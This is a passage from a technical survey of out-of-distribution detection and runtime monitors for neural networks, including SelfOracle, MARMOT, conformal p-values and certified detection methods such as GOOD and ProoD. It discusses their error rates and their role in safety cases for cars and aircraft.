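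In the original study, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use surprise values to recognise adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. It reached an AUROC of up to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.945 on CIFAR-10, but it had trained on 1,000 examples of the attack it had to detect. When they retrained networks on adversarial examples, choosing examples with a wide range of surprise improved accuracy by up to 77.5%.

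### Likelihood against distance

The same paper proposed a distance-based surprise score for classifiers. The score is the distance from the input's activations to those of the nearest training example of the predicted class, divided by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. Distances of 3 and 6 give a surprise of 0.5. Doubling all activations leaves the score unchanged. The score is not a density estimate, because it also depends on how close another class is.

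Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, compared the two versions on a digit classifier that they trained 100 times from different random starting points. On adversarial digits, the distance version had an average AUROC of 0.971 and the likelihood version 0.924. On digits with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast, the averages were 0.835 and 0.779. The likelihood version also varied more between the retrained networks. Its AUROC on adversarial digits ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, so a study of one network could have made it look mediocre or excellent. Weiss and colleagues tested only digits, but that is enough to show that the instability can occur. They also note that the choice of layer had moved the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82 in the original experiments.

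The standard software for estimating kernel densities can crash when it is used on many neurons, because of rounding errors in the covariance matrix of the activations, as Weiss and Tonella (2022) explain in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They prevent most of the crashes by keeping only the neurons that vary most and adding a small number to the matrix's diagonal. In the rare cases that remain, their program returns a surprise score of zero. This does little harm in an experiment, but a monitor that did the same would probably accept the input without raising an alarm.

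Their main experiment asked how well each score finds misclassified inputs. Labelling is expensive, so a tester wants to label the likely errors first. The measure for an ordering of N inputs with m errors at positions o₁, …, o_m is

1 − (o₁ + … + o_m) / (N × m) + 1 / (2N).

If ten inputs include two errors and the score puts them in positions 1 and 3, the result is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. A random order gives 50% on average. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary test set, then for one with corrupted inputs added, averaged over 100 trained networks:

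| Score | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5% / 65.1% | 61.0% / 64.3% | 49.8% / 47.3% | 55.8% / 56.1% | 152 s |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 89.9% / 68.6% | 64.3% / 64.3% | 56.1% / 53.0% | 65.8% / 64.1% | 60 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% / 69.7% | 76.7% / 71.5% | 61.2% / 57.9% | 66.2% / 65.2% | 1,060 s |
| 1 − highest class probability | 98.2% / 88.1% | 86.4% / 72.3% | 70.8% / 68.8% | 73.5% / 68.9% | 1 s |

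On CIFAR-10, ranking inputs by kernel density finds errors no sooner than ordering them at random. Fitting one Gaussian per class works at least as well in every column and takes less time, as expected, since kernel estimates work poorly in many dimensions. But the highest class probability, the oldest and simplest score, beats all three versions of surprise on every test set. Many errors are inputs that resemble the training data but fall between two classes, and the class probability measures that ambiguity directly.

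Surprise did better for choosing new training data, where a tester wants inputs that the training set represents poorly, whether or not the network gets them wrong. On corrupted film reviews, its distance-based and Mahalanobis versions clearly beat DeepGini, a score that is computed from the class probabilities and performs almost the same as the highest class probability.

The likelihood version has not done better in later comparisons. In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) tested ten existing methods, including all three kinds of surprise, on networks fine-tuned for corrupted images. Their own method trains a small model to predict errors from the network's outputs before and after fine-tuning. It came first or tied for first in all 92 tabulated combinations of dataset, corruption and labelling budget. None of the surprise scores came second in any combination, and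 the distance version was again the best of the three. Running time was no longer the main obstacle, since ranking 10,000 CIFAR-100 images took 63 seconds with the likelihood version and 26 with the highest class probability.

The runner-up in 27 of the 92 combinations was DATIS, which also places a bump on each nearby training example. It uses the bumps differently. For each class c, it computes

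(sum of the bumps of neighbours labelled c) / (sum of the bumps of all neighbours),

and then compares the predicted class with the strongest alternative. If every bump at the input were a thousand times lower, the result would be the same. DATIS thus discards the density and keeps only the comparison between classes, much as the highest class probability does. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used only corrupted images of known classes, so their results do not show how the methods rank inputs from new classes.

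### Discarding meaningless test inputs

Programs that generate test inputs automatically can produce images that nobody could label, and a network's errors on these images don't measure the network's quality. The upper limit in surprise coverage excludes them crudely. A more direct method is to train a generative model on real data and discard any generated input that has a low likelihood or a large reconstruction error under that model.

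The failures of image likelihoods limit this filter too. It could reject house numbers that are still easy to read, such as those with faint noise added by Kim and Yoon, and keep photographs blurred beyond recognition. The filter also cannot check whether the label is still correct. If a generator gradually turns a 7 into an ordinary 1, the result has a high density, but the correct answer in the test is still listed as 7.

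People still have to decide which inputs are valid. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left out the strongest of five corruption levels because even humans struggle to recognise the images. They also dropped some milder corruptions on which fine-tuning could not produce an accurate network.

### SelfOracle

In operation, the score must warn early enough for someone or something to act. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle to do this for networks that steer a car from camera images. These networks output a steering angle, so they have no class probabilities to check. There is often no single correct angle either, because a car can take a bend in several ways, and a slightly wrong angle in one frame may not matter. Stocco and Calzana therefore count only collisions and leaving the road as failures.

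SelfOracle works in five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving.
2. For each image, compute the reconstruction error e, the squared difference between image and reconstruction averaged over all pixel values.
3. Fit a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. Its density is f(e) = β^α / Γ(α) × e^(α−1) × exp(−βe), where Γ is the gamma function, α sets the shape and β the scale.
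4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and set the threshold so that a share ε of the fitted distribution lies above it.
5. While the car drives, average the errors of the last k frames and raise an alarm when the average reaches the threshold.

Reconstruction error is only loosely related to the density of images, so the density fitted here is that of the errors, not the images. A gamma distribution suits these errors because a sum of squared Gaussian errors approximately follows one. In one example in the paper, α is 15, which puts the threshold at 1.46 times the average error for ε = 5% and 1.70 times for ε = 1%.

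Averaging over time prevents alarms from a single odd frame. Suppose the usual error is 0.04, the threshold is 0.06 and the average covers the last k = 5 frames. One frame with an error of 0.12 raises the average to 0.056, which causes no alarm. A second such frame immediately after it raises the average to 0.072, and the alarm goes off. At about ten frames per second, waiting for the second frame delays the alarm by roughly a tenth of a second.

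Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor in a driving simulator. They ran three driving networks on three tracks under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition matched training. The other seven added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the cycle with one kind of weather. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

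| Monitor | ε | Failures anticipated | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 5% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 1% | 59.7% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Next-frame predictor | 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
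| DeepRoad | 5% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

SelfOracle anticipates 77% of failures at a threshold that raises false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows, and 56% at a stricter threshold. The paper's introduction reports the 77% figure alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the two figures come from different thresholds.

The claim that the monitor can warn up to six seconds ahead comes from a separate analysis, in which its performance fell only slightly as the required warning time grew. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the simulator made the weather worse gradually. A sudden obstacle would give no such warning.

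False alarms are also a bigger problem than they appear from the percentages. Under changed conditions, the variational autoencoder at ε = 5% gave 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms preceded a failure. Its AUROC was still 0.924 because windows before a failure were rare. The scoring also excluded repeated false alarms while the car was assumed to be recovering from the first. The variational autoencoder's count includes only 8,649 windows without an imminent failure, compared with 16,242 for an autoencoder that never raised an alarm. If all the missing windows were repeated alarms, the variational autoencoder was silent in just 47% of the windows without an imminent failure.

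The next-frame predictor compares each image with a prediction from the preceding ones. Its scores gave the best ranking, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.329 compared with 0.320 for the variational autoencoder, but its threshold was so high that it anticipated only a tenth of the failures. DeepRoad, which compares features of the image with those of stored training images, did much worse than the best autoencoders. Stocco and Calzana had to write their own version of DeepRoad because its code was not public.

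### Later monitors and supervisors

SelfOracle looks only at the camera image, so it gives the same score whichever driving network is installed. If engineers replaced a good network with one trained on wrong labels, the alarms would not change. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, address this by checking whether the network's outputs are consistent. One of their five checks mirrors the image and runs the network again. The steering angle should change sign, so the score is

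|steering for the original + steering for the mirrored image|.

If the network steers 0.20 to the right and then 0.18 to the left, the score is 0.02. If it steers 0.20 to the right and then 0.05 to the left, the score is 0.15. The other checks reduce the brightness, increase the contrast, add noise or blur the image. These changes should leave the angle about the same. Each check needs only one extra run of the network. A network that is consistently wrong would pass, for example one that ignores an obstacle in both versions of the image.

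Ayerdi and colleagues tested the method on a small physical vehicle and in simulated driving. On the vehicle, it identified up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and all internal ones, such as networks trained on mislabelled data. In simulation, it identified up to 54% of external anomalies and up to 88% of internal ones. They report that it matched or beat SelfOracle and two monitors based on disagreement between networks. They stopped using fitted distributions to set thresholds because some monitors' scores did not fit any standard distribution, and instead made the thresholds proportional to the highest score in the training data.

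Comparisons like this are hard to interpret when every paper uses its own data and measures. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposed a common test for supervisors, as some engineers call runtime monitors. The test has seven measures and six cases, which range from handwritten characters to real driving at night and in rain. Two of the measures describe the whole system instead of the score alone: the largest share of inputs that the supervisor can accept while the network keeps its original accuracy, and the share that it can accept without letting through any foreign input.

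Henriksson and colleagues demonstrated a supervisor on a network that classified CIFAR-10 with 91.9% accuracy. They mixed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 from TinyImageNet and counted every answer on a TinyImageNet image as an error, which lowered overall accuracy to 46%. A perfect supervisor would restore the original accuracy by accepting only the CIFAR-10 half of the images. Their supervisor used the highest class probability as its score and had an AUROC of 0.857. Some errors remained even among the images with the highest probabilities, so no threshold could remove them all.

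### Monitoring the operating conditions

A monitor can also check conditions that engineers have declared in advance. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built such a monitor for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. If a neural network detects people in the camera images, the aircraft aborts the landing. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests with a drone in place of the taxi and puppets for people.

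They distinguish the operational domain, in which the aircraft may fly, from the operational design domain, in which the network is meant to work:

| Condition | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four partly overlapping zones on the airfield |

The network has limits on height and speed because a person covers fewer pixels from a greater height, and speed blurs the image. Torens and colleagues set these limits from the available training data and their own engineering judgment. The limits put the last 20 metres of a landing outside the network's domain, so the decision to land has to be made earlier or be based on something else.

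The monitor also measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It checks these values against fixed limits, which remove images that are too dark or blurred for any purpose, and against their distribution in the training images. Counting how often each value occurs in the training data amounts to a one-dimensional density estimate. This second check resembles the density of states method, but uses simple image statistics instead of likelihoods. Like that method, it should catch blank or blurred frames that a test for low likelihood would accept.

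Like other whole-frame scores, however, these statistics can miss small objects. If someone on the landing site wore clothing unlike any in the training images, the network might fail to detect them, but brightness and entropy would hardly change, so the monitor might not raise an alarm.

According to Torens and colleagues, the flight tests indicate that monitoring the operating conditions can support both performance and safety. This evidence is modest because the flights took place in good weather over one airfield with a uniform background. The tests show that such a monitor can run on a real aircraft, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would miss a dangerous condition elsewhere.

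### The monitor in a safety argument

Before a dangerous machine goes into service, its maker usually has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the machine is safe enough. For ordinary software, part of the evidence comes from reading the code and testing every branch. The car-industry standard ISO 26262 requires these techniques, but Henriksson and colleagues point out that engineers cannot apply them directly to a neural network's millions of learned weights. They propose running a supervisor beside the network and switching to a "safe track" when the input looks unfamiliar. The safe track contains no machine learning, so engineers can certify it by the usual methods.

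Aviation has a similar design, called runtime assurance. In the version the standards body ASTM describes, a safety monitor checks the outputs of a complex function and switches to a recovery function if they exceed a limit. Torens and colleagues also monitor the inputs, so the system can switch before the network produces a dangerous output.

An argument of this kind requires that the network be reliable enough on the inputs the monitor accepts, that the monitor catch enough of the dangerous ones in time, and that the fallback be safe whenever the monitor switches to it. A foreignness score supports only the claim about the monitor. If a monitor anticipates 77% of failures, the figure reported for SelfOracle, and the fallback always works, 23% of the failures would remain, about a fourfold reduction. The network itself would still have to provide most of the safety. The fallback would also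 have to be safe in ordinary traffic, because false alarms would trigger it there. Hodge and colleagues give human intervention and automatic fallback as examples. A human needs time to take over, while an automatic stop can itself be dangerous on a fast road.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. According to Torens and colleagues, its objectives require monitoring of both the operational design domain and out-of-distribution inputs. EASA defines the design domain to include the ranges and distribution of the operating conditions, and allows the limits to depend on each other. For example, an engineer might set a lower speed limit near the ground, where motion blurs the image more.

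EASA defines out-of-distribution data in the usual way, but adds that data collected at a different time are likely to qualify. Read strictly, this could include data from nearly every flight after the network was trained. Developers therefore still have to state which differences matter and justify the threshold, with little help from the definition.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for machine learning in aviation was still in preparation when Torens and colleagues wrote. The older software standard, DO-178C, does not account for how a network depends on its training data.

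Aviation took the idea of an operational design domain from the car industry, which also has standards for describing one. Henriksson and colleagues direct later work on driving to ISO/PAS 21448, a January 2019 standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that can arise even when no component has failed. They do not claim that their own evaluation would satisfy ISO 26262.

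### Is a foreign input the same as a wrong output?

Passengers and operators care about wrong outputs, which an OOD score does not measure. Suppose a network gets 45 of 900 in-distribution inputs wrong and 40 of 100 OOD inputs wrong. A perfect OOD monitor raises an alarm on each of the 100 OOD inputs and no others. It catches 40 of the 85 errors, misses the other 45, and stops the system 60 times when the output was correct. A better density model could not improve these figures, because the monitor already separates the two kinds of input perfectly.

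Experiments show both kinds of mismatch. SelfOracle's training images contained no rain, snow or fog, but most of its alarms under changed conditions were not followed by a failure. In the study by Weiss and Tonella, likelihood-based surprise did no better than chance at finding errors on CIFAR-10. The usual benchmarks can hide the problem because they treat any image from another dataset as an error. TinyImageNet includes animals and vehicles that also belong to CIFAR-10's classes, so Henriksson and colleagues may count a correctly labelled animal as a mistake.

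This is a good reason to prefer class probabilities for finding errors among inputs similar to the training data, but a weaker reason to abandon OOD monitors altogether. On inputs far from the training data, a density may catch errors that class probabilities can miss. Networks that output a steering angle have no class probabilities. An error detector trained on recorded failures may not recognise failures in conditions nobody has recorded.

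Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has a role in the safety argument. A network's 2% error rate on daylight test images is no evidence of its error rate at night. An alarm at nightfall warns the operator that the test results no longer apply. The alarm is therefore justified even when the network's output is correct, although it will seem unjustified to a passenger whose car stops for no visible reason.

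Dario and colleagues' separation of the two kinds of monitor is therefore useful. An OOD monitor can check whether the test evidence still applies, while a second monitor looks for errors where it does. Engineers can also reduce harmless alarms over time. Weiss and Tonella describe a cycle in which developers collect unusual inputs from a system in use, label the most informative ones and add them to the next version's tests or training data. If the network handles rain well, the developers can add rain to the declared conditions and refit the monitor so that it no longer stops the car when it rains.

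## What error rate can a monitor guarantee?

A safety argument needs to state how often the monitor is wrong. Engineers can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate with any score if they calibrate it on inputs from the same source as the ID inputs the monitor will receive in use. They can't guarantee a limit on the rate of missed OOD inputs without assumptions about what those inputs look like, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved.

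### From a score to an alarm

Stocco and Calzana set SelfOracle's threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to reconstruction errors, so the false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the fit. A simpler method needs no fitted distribution. Engineers score a calibration set of ID inputs that were not used in training and set the threshold at a quantile of these scores. For a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when an input scores higher than 95% of the calibration set.

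The conformal p-value turns this into an exact guarantee, even for a small calibration set. For n calibration inputs,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1).

If n = 99 and three calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04. A monitor that raises an alarm at p-values of 0.05 or less will flag an input if no more than four of the 99 calibration scores match or exceed the input's score.

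If the new input is ID, it and the calibration inputs are 100 draws from the same source, so its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 5% chance of being among the top five, and ties can only lower this. The argument requires the 100 inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The score must also not depend on the calibration data, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes in its summary of the method. Engineers who use the calibration set to choose between several scores need a fresh set for the p-values.

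Without the added 1s, an input that scores higher than the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero and set off an alarm at any threshold. When n is 99, one ID input in 100 scores this high. With the 1s, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 here, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

The argument holds whatever the score measures. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any detector trained only on ID data. Even random scores would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but they would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. A bad density can catch even fewer. Kim and Yoon's flow had an AUROC of 0.026 on house numbers, which implies that it catches less than 3% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

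### One calibration set for many inputs

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. Bates and colleagues point out that an operator has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative. If its scores are unusually low, the threshold is too low for every later input. With 99 calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about 9% of them. With 9,999 inputs, the rate is between 4.6% and 5.4% for about 95% of sets.

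Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with a probability the operator chooses, they are valid at every threshold for the operator's own calibration set. This makes OOD inputs harder to detect. For example, an operator with 99 calibration inputs might want to be 90% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Even if this has to hold at only one threshold, the operator can flag an input only if at most one calibration score is as high as the input's. Without the 90% requirement, the limit would be four.

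P-values that share a calibration set are also not independent. This matters when an operator tests whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Fisher's method, a standard test for this, adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, Fisher's method has a false alarm rate of 20.5% when designed for 5%. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the calibration set.

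### Combining evidence over time

At 20 camera frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame means one false alarm per second on average. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore combine many p-values before raising an alarm. They tested their monitor on a simulated car that estimates its distance to a stopped car from camera images and brakes. The monitor works in four steps:

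1. A VAE trained on 8,160 images draws N reconstructions of the current frame.
2. The software computes the squared error of each reconstruction and ranks it against the errors for 2,040 calibration images, which gives N p-values.
3. It combines them into M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.
4. It adds up the evidence from successive frames by S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ), and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ.

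M is a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. With ε fixed at 0.5, each p-value multiplies the money by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are uniform, this factor averages exactly 1. The integral averages over all values of ε, so there is no need to choose one. If successive p-values are independent and uniform, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of M ever reaching 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

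S in the last step is a cumulative sum, which ignores brief disturbances. With N = 10, one tested setting was δ = 6 and τ = 156. If log M is 2 on ordinary frames, S stays at zero. If log M jumps to 36, S grows by 30 per frame and passes the threshold after six frames, or 0.3 seconds.

Cai and Koutsoukos treat the p-values of the N reconstructions as independent, but this is doubtful because all of them come from the same frame. If an ID frame contains something the VAE reconstructs badly, all N errors are large. Ten p-values of 0.01 would multiply the martingale's value by about 9.8 million at ε = 0.5, even though about one ID frame in 100 has a p-value that low. In one ID run, a speed-limit sign briefly raised the monitor's score.

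A second version of the monitor replaces the VAE with a one-class network and takes one p-value from each of the last N frames. But successive video frames are not exchangeable with the calibration images, because an unusual object stays in view from one frame to the next. The probability that ten ID frames all have p-values of 0.02 or less is about 10⁻¹⁷ if the frames are independent, but close to 2% if they are nearly identical. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that this dependence makes the martingale grow even on ID video. They limit the problem with a short window, in which they assume that frames differ only by noise. Such frames would still share the same unusual object, so their p-values would not be independent.

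The error rates of both versions are therefore measurements, not guarantees. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 frames. With these settings, the monitors raised zero to two false alarms in 108 ID runs and detected all 92 runs in which rain became heavier than in training. Delays averaged 12 to 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. The car travels 25 to 28 metres in one second at its initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h. Even zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run, and the only run whose length they report lasted seven seconds.

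The VAE version takes about 37 milliseconds per frame with N = 10 and about 75 with N = 20, so it cannot keep up at N = 20 when frames arrive every 50 milliseconds. The one-class version takes about 2 milliseconds.

Detection still depends on the underlying score. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a related monitor for airport images, which was trained on aircraft and ground vehicles and had to flag people as unknown. Its AUROC was about 0.85.

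### Why most alarms can be false

A guaranteed false-alarm rate does not tell an operator how many alarms are real. If a share π of inputs is OOD, the monitor catches a share d of them, and it flags a share a of ID inputs, then the share of alarms that are real is

π d / (π d + (1 − π) a).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the monitor flags 5% of ID inputs and catches 66% of OOD ones, which is close to the best average in Müller and Hein's comparison of ImageNet detectors. Among 100,000 inputs, the monitor catches 66 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs, so only about one alarm in 77 is for an OOD input.

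Catching every OOD input would hardly help at this threshold, because the roughly fifty false alarms per thousand inputs would remain. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% helps more, but the monitor then misses more OOD inputs. If the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, detection falls from 66% to about 15%. About one alarm in eight is then real, and the monitor misses about 85 of the 100 OOD inputs.

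Bates and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ID inputs among the flagged ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate below α for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets, even though the p-values depend on each other.

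The procedure needs more calibration data when OOD inputs are rare. If only one input in a batch of 1,000 is flagged at α = 10%, its p-value must be 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can decide, so it suits a bank reviewing the day's transactions better than a car that must decide immediately whether to brake.

### Inputs chosen to mislead the monitor

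An adversary can choose OOD inputs that ordinary density, distance and confidence scores fail to flag. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only ID inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives figures for a monitor that updates itself during use. When an adversary chose the OOD inputs, the average false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.8%, as certified, while the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because the most heavily altered inputs closely resembled ID ones.

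To guarantee detection, researchers first have to state which inputs the guarantee covers. One choice is everything sufficiently far from the training data. Ordinary networks with piecewise linear activation functions fail there, because their confidence keeps growing in almost every direction away from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, correct this with two density models beside the classifier, p(x) for ID images and q(x) for a broad collection of web images. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, the probability of class k out of K becomes

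(p(x) × classifier's probability of k + q(x) / K) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps q's Gaussians wider than p's. As a result, p shrinks faster than q far from the data, and every class probability approaches 1/K. For example, suppose p is N(0, 1), q is N(0, 4), and a ten-class network is completely certain everywhere. The combined confidence is 70% at x = 0, 16% at x = 3 and 10.02% at x = 5. Gaussian mixtures describe photographs poorly, but Meinke and Hein chose them because nobody can control the likelihood of a VAE or a flow far from its training data.

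The same formula limits confidence throughout a region around a given input. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest region around each in which their model's confidence stays below 1.1/K, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched these regions for inputs that other detectors would accept. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.988 on ordinary noise and 0.000 on the inputs found this way. Another detector, trained on altered outliers, kept an AUROC of 0.999 but has no guarantee. The comparison favours Meinke and Hein's model because they chose the regions by what it could certify.

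The classification error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for the plain network. The guarantee is of limited use, however, because random noise is among the easiest OOD inputs to recognise. Photographs of unfamiliar objects lie much closer to the training data, where the Gaussian mixtures are too crude to certify anything useful.

### Certified neighbourhoods

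Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certify photographs too. They calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence over all versions of an OOD image in which no colour value changes by more than a small amount. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each value with a range. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 may each change by up to 0.01, a neuron that computes 3a − 2b has an output between 0.65 and 0.75. The next layer takes these output ranges as its inputs.

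The resulting limit is always valid but can be loose. For example, if a later neuron subtracts two outputs that are always equal, the true result is zero, but if each output has a range of 0.65 to 0.75, the calculated range is −0.1 to 0.1. Such errors accumulate with depth, so the method works only for fairly shallow networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues train networks to lower the limits on 50 million web images, a method they call GOOD. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 is certified to have confidence below 22.7% on every allowed version of the image.

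The table gives AUROC on ordinary OOD images, AUROC on the worst versions a search found, and the certified lower limit on AUROC. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns. GOOD-80 applies the certified limit only to the easiest 80% of the training outliers, since some of these web images show CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training data / OOD data (largest change) | Method | Ordinary | Worst found | Guaranteed |
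|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 (0.03) | Outlier exposure | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 (0.03) | GOOD-100 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (0.01) | Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (0.01) | GOOD-80 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (0.01) | GOOD-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Digits / letters (0.3) | Outlier exposure | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0 |
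| Digits / letters (0.3) | GOOD-100 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

The guarantee is strong when in-distribution and OOD images differ clearly, as photographs and house numbers do. For CIFAR-100, the best guarantee is barely above chance, and obtaining it lowers the AUROC on ordinary images from 0.924 to 0.700. These guarantees also apply only to particular test sets, so they don't help detect a new OOD image that already receives high confidence.

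Bitterwolf and colleagues report that GOOD-80 reaches 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost matching the 90.7% for outlier exposure. But both figures come from the same shallow design, and Meinke and Hein's deeper network reached 94.2%. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) consider the lower accuracy a serious drawback. They add that GOOD uses more memory than a ResNet-50 and does not scale to ImageNet.

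Their remedy, ProoD, certifies only a separate network that distinguishes ID images from outliers. If this network gives an image a probability s of being ID, the probability of class k becomes

s × classifier's probability of k + (1 − s) / K.

An ideally trained outlier-exposure network estimates the same combination. The classifier's probability is at most 1, so the confidence is at most (K − 1)/K × s + 1/K. With ten classes, if s stays below 0.2 for all allowed versions of an image, the confidence stays below 28%. This bound holds whatever the classifier computes, so the classifier can have any design, and Meinke and colleagues report practically no loss in accuracy or ordinary detection. A constraint on the separate network's last layer also lowers confidence far from the training data.

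The separate network tends to give low values of s even to ID images, so Meinke and colleagues add a constant to its output. This raises s for ID images but weakens the guarantee. A constant of 3 multiplies the odds of being ID by about 20, so an upper limit of 0.2 on s becomes 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) avoids interval bounds by averaging a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r can raise the averaged confidence by at most 0.80 × r/σ. With σ = 0.25, a confidence of 20% can rise to at most 52% within a distance of 0.1. Spread evenly over a small colour image, that distance changes each colour value by less than half a brightness step. The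 paper also gives a limit for a larger radius, but when the confidence is above about 66%, that limit exceeds 100% and so excludes nothing.

Smoothing works with any classifier and needs no special training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) continues this line of work. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one, and it holds only with high probability because software estimates the average from a finite number of copies. A network that takes 4 milliseconds per image would take 4 seconds to process 1,000 copies one after another.
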